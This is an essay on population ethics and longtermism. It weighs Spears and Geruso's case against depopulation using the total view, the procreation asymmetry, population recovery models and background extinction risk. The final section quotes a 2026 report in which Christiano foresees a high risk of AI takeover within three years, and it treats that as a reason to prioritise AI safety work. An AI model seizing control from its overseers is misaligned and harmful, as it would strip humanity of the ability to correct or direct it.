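Spears' argument follows from the total view, which holds that an outcome is better if it contains more wellbeing in total. On a made-up scale, ten billion people with a wellbeing of 80 each would be a better outcome than five billion with 100 each, because the totals are 800 billion and 500 billion. Many longtermists regard extinction as so bad because of the same view. Anyone who relies on it for that conclusion must also count the people who are never born because of low birth rates.

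The philosopher Derek Parfit showed that adding up wellbeing in this way can favor a much larger population with much worse lives. Ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100 have a total of one trillion. Two trillion people with a wellbeing of 1, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of two trillion, so the total view ranks their world higher. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Philosophers have spent decades trying to avoid it, and several have proved that no theory can do so while keeping certain other attractive principles.

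In a 2021 statement in *Utilitas*, Spears, Zuber and colleagues argue that the field now gives the problem too much attention. The 29 signatories, who include Greaves, MacAskill and Ord, hold that avoiding the conclusion should no longer be the central goal of research, and that a theory can be adequate without avoiding it. The proofs partly support them, since every theory has an unattractive implication. But their agreement does not make the conclusion easier to accept, and a reader who finds it absurd can still reject the total view.

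Geruso and Spears also reply on economic grounds that, if scale effects are real, a larger population is better off on average as well as in total, so choosing stabilization over depopulation does not mean trading quality of life for population size. Someone who cares only about average wellbeing should then choose stabilization too. This reply depends on the evidence for scale effects, which Marois and Lutz dispute for moderately low fertility.

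### People who never exist

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist in any case. A child who is never conceived is not such a person, so a century of small families harms no one by leaving that child out. Depopulation through low birth rates also kills nobody, whereas *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that sudden extinction would kill everyone alive (7.6 billion people when the paper was written), which is a vast harm on any view. The two losses are therefore very different on a person-affecting view, although the total view treats them as similar.

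On a person-affecting view, the decline matters only for its effect on people who live through it, such as patients whose hospital closes. That effect becomes hard to count over centuries because different birth rates lead to different children. Hardly anyone alive in 2400 would exist in both a shrinking world and a stable one. On a strict version of the view, the shrinking world therefore can't be worse for the people who exist only in it, even if they are poor and sick. Many philosophers treat this as a reason to reject the strict version.

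A more common position is the procreation asymmetry. It holds that there is a reason not to create a miserable life, but no reason to create a happy one just because it would be happy. Philosophers often defend the asymmetry as intuitive, and in 2020 Spears published a survey to test whether it is. Participants read about a happy couple who had two children and were unsure about having another. They judged whether various facts about the new child would be an ethical reason to have it, a reason not to, or irrelevant.

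Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears’s ‘The Asymmetry of Population Ethics’*, reports the results before criticizing them. In two samples, of 232 and 186 people, about 74 percent said an especially happy life would be a reason to have a child and an especially unhappy life would be a reason not to. Only 12.5 and 15.1 percent gave answers that fit the asymmetry.

Aaron argues that people who believe in the asymmetry could also have given the majority's answers. A happy child might delight its parents and siblings. In a later study, Spears told participants that everyone else would be equally well off either way, and this made no difference, but Aaron replies that the parents in the story might not know that. The couple might also hesitate because they fear the child would be ill or unhappy. Learning that the child would be happy removes that fear, and a participant who had to choose between three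 answers would probably mark it as a reason in favor.

A further objection draws on a defense of the asymmetry. If the bad things in a life count against creating it and the good things never count in favor, then it seems people should avoid creating any life, because every life contains some pain. The philosopher Johann Frick answers that good things can cancel out bad ones without being reasons to create anyone. Aaron points out that participants who held this view had no answer option that matched it.

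Support was also lower when Spears asked about quality of life on a scale from 0 to 10. According to Aaron's reading of the graphs, at most about 47 percent of participants counted even a life rated 10 as a reason to have the child. In one of these studies, the figure was about 56 percent among people who first took a short test that prompts careful thinking, and 38 percent among the others. That difference supports Spears's position because it suggests that reflection does not lead people toward the asymmetry.

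Aaron's criticism defeats the claim that three-quarters of people see a reason to create happy lives for their own sake, but it does not show that they believe the opposite. Aaron notes that whether such a reason exists matters beyond family decisions, because the reasons to prevent extinction might be much weaker if the asymmetry is true.

### Suffering

Other critics accept that good lives add value but argue that bad ones subtract it. If the population doubled and everything else grew in proportion, 560 million people would live with depression instead of 280 million, and 1.4 million would die by suicide each year instead of 700,000. More people would also be tortured or live through wars. The total view already includes this suffering in its sum, which can still be positive if most lives are good. That will not satisfy someone who thinks no number of pleasant lives can make up for extreme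 suffering.

Animals are a harder problem for Spears, because a larger population eats more chickens and fish. He told Hear This Idea that he cares about the effects on animals and that the remedy is to reduce the harm each person does. His example is fine-particle pollution in China, which fell by more than half in the decade or so after 2013 while the population grew by about 50 million. He gave no comparable example for farmed animals. A total view that includes animals could therefore favor a smaller population for as long as factory farming lasts. But people also displace wild animals, and if most insects and fish have bad lives, as some advocates believe, a larger human population might reduce suffering overall. Nobody knows enough about these effects to say which is larger.

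### Permanent and temporary losses

If lives are good on the whole and the total view is right, the loss from depopulation depends mainly on how long it lasts. The table illustrates this using MacAskill's figure of 5 × 10^16 possible future lives, and is not a forecast. The last column gives the increase in the risk of immediate extinction that would cause the same loss of lives on average.

| What happens to the population | Future lives lost | Equal to an added extinction risk of |
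|---|---|---|
| Fertility never returns to replacement | All but about 30 billion | Almost 100 percent |
| It settles for good at one billion | 4.5 × 10^16 | 90 percent |
| It stays at one billion for 1,000 years, then returns to ten billion | 90 billion | About two in a million |

In the last case, the population is nine billion smaller for ten lifetimes of 100 years, so 90 billion lives are missing. That is about eleven times the number of people alive today, but a tiny fraction of 5 × 10^16. If the smaller population also raised the risk of extinction during those 1,000 years by one percentage point, the expected loss from that added risk would be 5 × 10^14 lives, more than 5,000 times the loss from the decline itself. For a temporary decline, the asteroid example and Kuruc's work on the speed of history therefore matter far more than the number of missing people.

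A permanent decline can be a loss comparable to extinction even if humanity survives. In *Depopulation and Longtermism*, a 2025 overview of the chapter, Geruso writes of a threat that could cause extinction "or a big, enduring loss short of extinction". The scenario in the second row would fit the usual definition of an existential catastrophe, even though a billion people might live very well in it.

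Geruso and Spears give a reason to fear that a loss would last. They suspect that most people will never believe the best population size is larger than the one they are used to. After a long decline, a world of one billion would seem normal. Decline might therefore be "a one-way ratchet" that humanity can at best stop, but never reverse. Societies may also organize their economies and customs around small families, which Lutz and other demographers have called a low-fertility trap.

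If the ratchet is real, a year's delay before recovery, which shrinks the final population by about 0.7 percent on the path toward 1.66, would lose as many lives as an extra 0.7 percentage points of extinction risk. Spears says he does not specify whether the world should stabilize at eight billion or four billion, since either would be better than continued decline. But with a permanent ratchet, stabilizing at four billion would mean half as many future lives as stabilizing at eight billion, which is a very large loss on the total view.

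But the ratchet would have to hold for a very long time. It is plausible that people will resist growth for a few centuries because they are used to a smaller world, but much less plausible that they will do so for 500 million years. Humanity grew from one billion to eight billion after 1800 without anyone first being persuaded that eight billion was the right number. If the ratchet held for only 10,000 years, the loss would be 900 billion lives, the same as the expected loss from an extinction risk of about 18 in a million.

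### Do populations recover from a shock?

Longtermists have relied on recovery in another argument. Parfit compared peace, a catastrophe that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two catastrophes was much greater than the difference between peace and the first catastrophe, because the 1 percent who survived could rebuild and have descendants for millions of years. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, accept his ethics and ask whether standard population models support the claim that the survivors could recover.

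They divide the share of all present and future lives that would be lost in an event by the share of people now alive whom it would kill, and call the result the long-term value ratio. Extinction has a ratio of 1, because both shares are 100 percent. A war that kills half of humanity has a ratio near 0 if the population soon recovers, 1 if it stays half as large as it would have been, and more than 1 if it shrinks further. The ratio shows where a donor's money does the most good only if governments already divide their spending so that the last dollar spent on each risk does equal good for people now alive.

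The answer then depends on what determines family size. In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. After a disaster, the survivors have more land each, become richer and have more children until the population returns to its old limit. Parfit's argument depends on this recovery, but since the industrial revolution people have become richer and had fewer children. If social norms determine family size instead, survivors have as many children as they would have had without the disaster, and the population stays proportionally smaller until the norms change.

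Economists more often use the Barro-Becker model, in which parents value both their own consumption and having children. A disaster that spares buildings and machines makes survivors richer, so they can afford more children. It also raises wages, so they give up more income when they spend time on children. When Alexandrie and Eden put standard numbers into the model, populations partly recovered from losses below about 13 percent. Larger losses grew over time, and the ratio was highest for a loss of about 35 percent. Alexandrie and Eden take this only as a sign that ratios above 1 are possible.

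They are more confident about disasters that destroy people and capital in equal proportion. If a nuclear war killed half the population and destroyed half the factories, each worker would have as much equipment as before. Wages and the economic reasons for having children would not change, so the population would stay half as large as it would have been without the war. Alexandrie, summarizing the 2025 version of the chapter, concludes that nothing in these models guarantees recovery.

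This helps Spears, because a missing birth can have the same lasting effect as a death. In the Barro-Becker model, even a temporary change in fertility may change the population permanently. But the size of the loss depends heavily on whether the effect lasts, as one of Alexandrie and Eden's calculations shows. They estimate that $5,000 of bed nets saves a life, and that another $40,000 would supply that person's share of the world's capital. If the larger population lasts and the future holds 10^24 lives, spending $100 this way adds 2.75 × 10^11 lives. That is about a thousand times what Greaves and MacAskill estimated for spending on biosecurity. Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking the number literally, and it is hard to believe that saving one family from malaria today will make humanity proportionally larger for millions of years.

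They also describe two ways the Malthusian model could become relevant again. Evolution might favor people who want large families, or AI might drive growth until energy or land runs short. Either would make recovery more likely and extinction uniquely bad again.

### How long humanity has left

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, uses Geruso and Spears' projection to argue against longtermists. Estimates of the value of preventing extinction usually multiply the number of people Earth or the galaxy could support by the time humanity might last. Thorstad objects that this neglects population dynamics, because the number of people a planet could support is a poor guide to how many children people will have. If only 20 to 30 billion births remain, preventing extinction saves at most that many future lives, and improving lives today becomes relatively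 more important.

The objection is weaker if the population might recover. Suppose it has a 1 percent chance of returning to ten billion and staying there for MacAskill's full 500 million years. That chance alone adds 5 × 10^14 expected lives, over 15,000 times as many as the 30 billion. Low fertility would then reduce the value of preventing extinction about a hundredfold, but that value would still be enormous.

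Thorstad's other objection, about background risk, is stronger. A society that survives one threat still faces all the others. The second column of the table below gives his estimates of expected future lives if ten billion people live in each century until extinction. The last column applies the same risks to the temporary decline described above.

| Extinction risk per century | Expected future lives | Share lost if the first 1,000 years have one billion people |
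|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10^13 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 10^12 | 9% |
| 20% | 4 × 10^10 | 80% |

A thousand-year dip in population is trivial if humanity will last 500 million years. But if existential risk is 20 percent in every century, those thousand years contain most of the lives that humanity can expect to have, so losing nine-tenths of the population for that long is nearly as bad as losing it permanently. Thorstad notes that many longtermists put existential risk this century at 15 to 20 percent. They can treat a temporary decline as minor only if they expect the risk to fall steeply after this century.

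### Births or AI first?

The philosopher Chappell (2025) reviewed *After the Spike* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good they can. He called fertility below replacement "perhaps the simplest and most probable extinction risk around". Critics replied that extinction would require birth rates to stay low long after depopulation had transformed society, and that any group with larger families would come to dominate. Chappell answered that low fertility is the only risk now on course to cause extinction. He conceded that his case was weakest on high-fertility groups, but added that if only illiberal ones survived, humanity might still lose much of its potential.

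His description is too strong when applied to extinction itself. Low fertility may well last for generations, but Geruso and Spears themselves see little chance that it will continue down to the last couple. The description works better as a warning that humanity could survive at a smaller size, or shrink and then be wiped out by some other disaster.

The debate was also about how urgently to act. *Population After a Catastrophe* sets out the case for waiting, which is that the world population will take centuries to fall below one billion, leaving time to reverse the decline or make it irrelevant. Others worried that delay makes recovery harder, since voters without children may support pensions over help for parents, making parenthood even less attractive. One of Geruso and Spears' collaborators put his agreement that depopulation is bad at only 60 percent, because adding people might also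 bring dangerous technology sooner.

One participant wanted governments and mainstream donors to spend more on depopulation, but did not want effective altruists to move any money or staff away from AI risk, animal welfare or global poverty. The participant put AI first because it could determine the long-term future within years or decades. Some researchers now expect this sooner. *"Sock puppets"*, a Forbes Australia (2026) report on that November's Hinton Lectures in Toronto, quotes Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

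If he is roughly right, longtermists have more reason to spend their next dollar on reducing AI risk than on depopulation. An AI catastrophe could end humanity before its population peaks, and no later rise in birth rates could undo that. The argument gives demographers less reason to change fields, because few have the skills to make AI safer, and research into why births are falling may take decades to produce anything governments can use.
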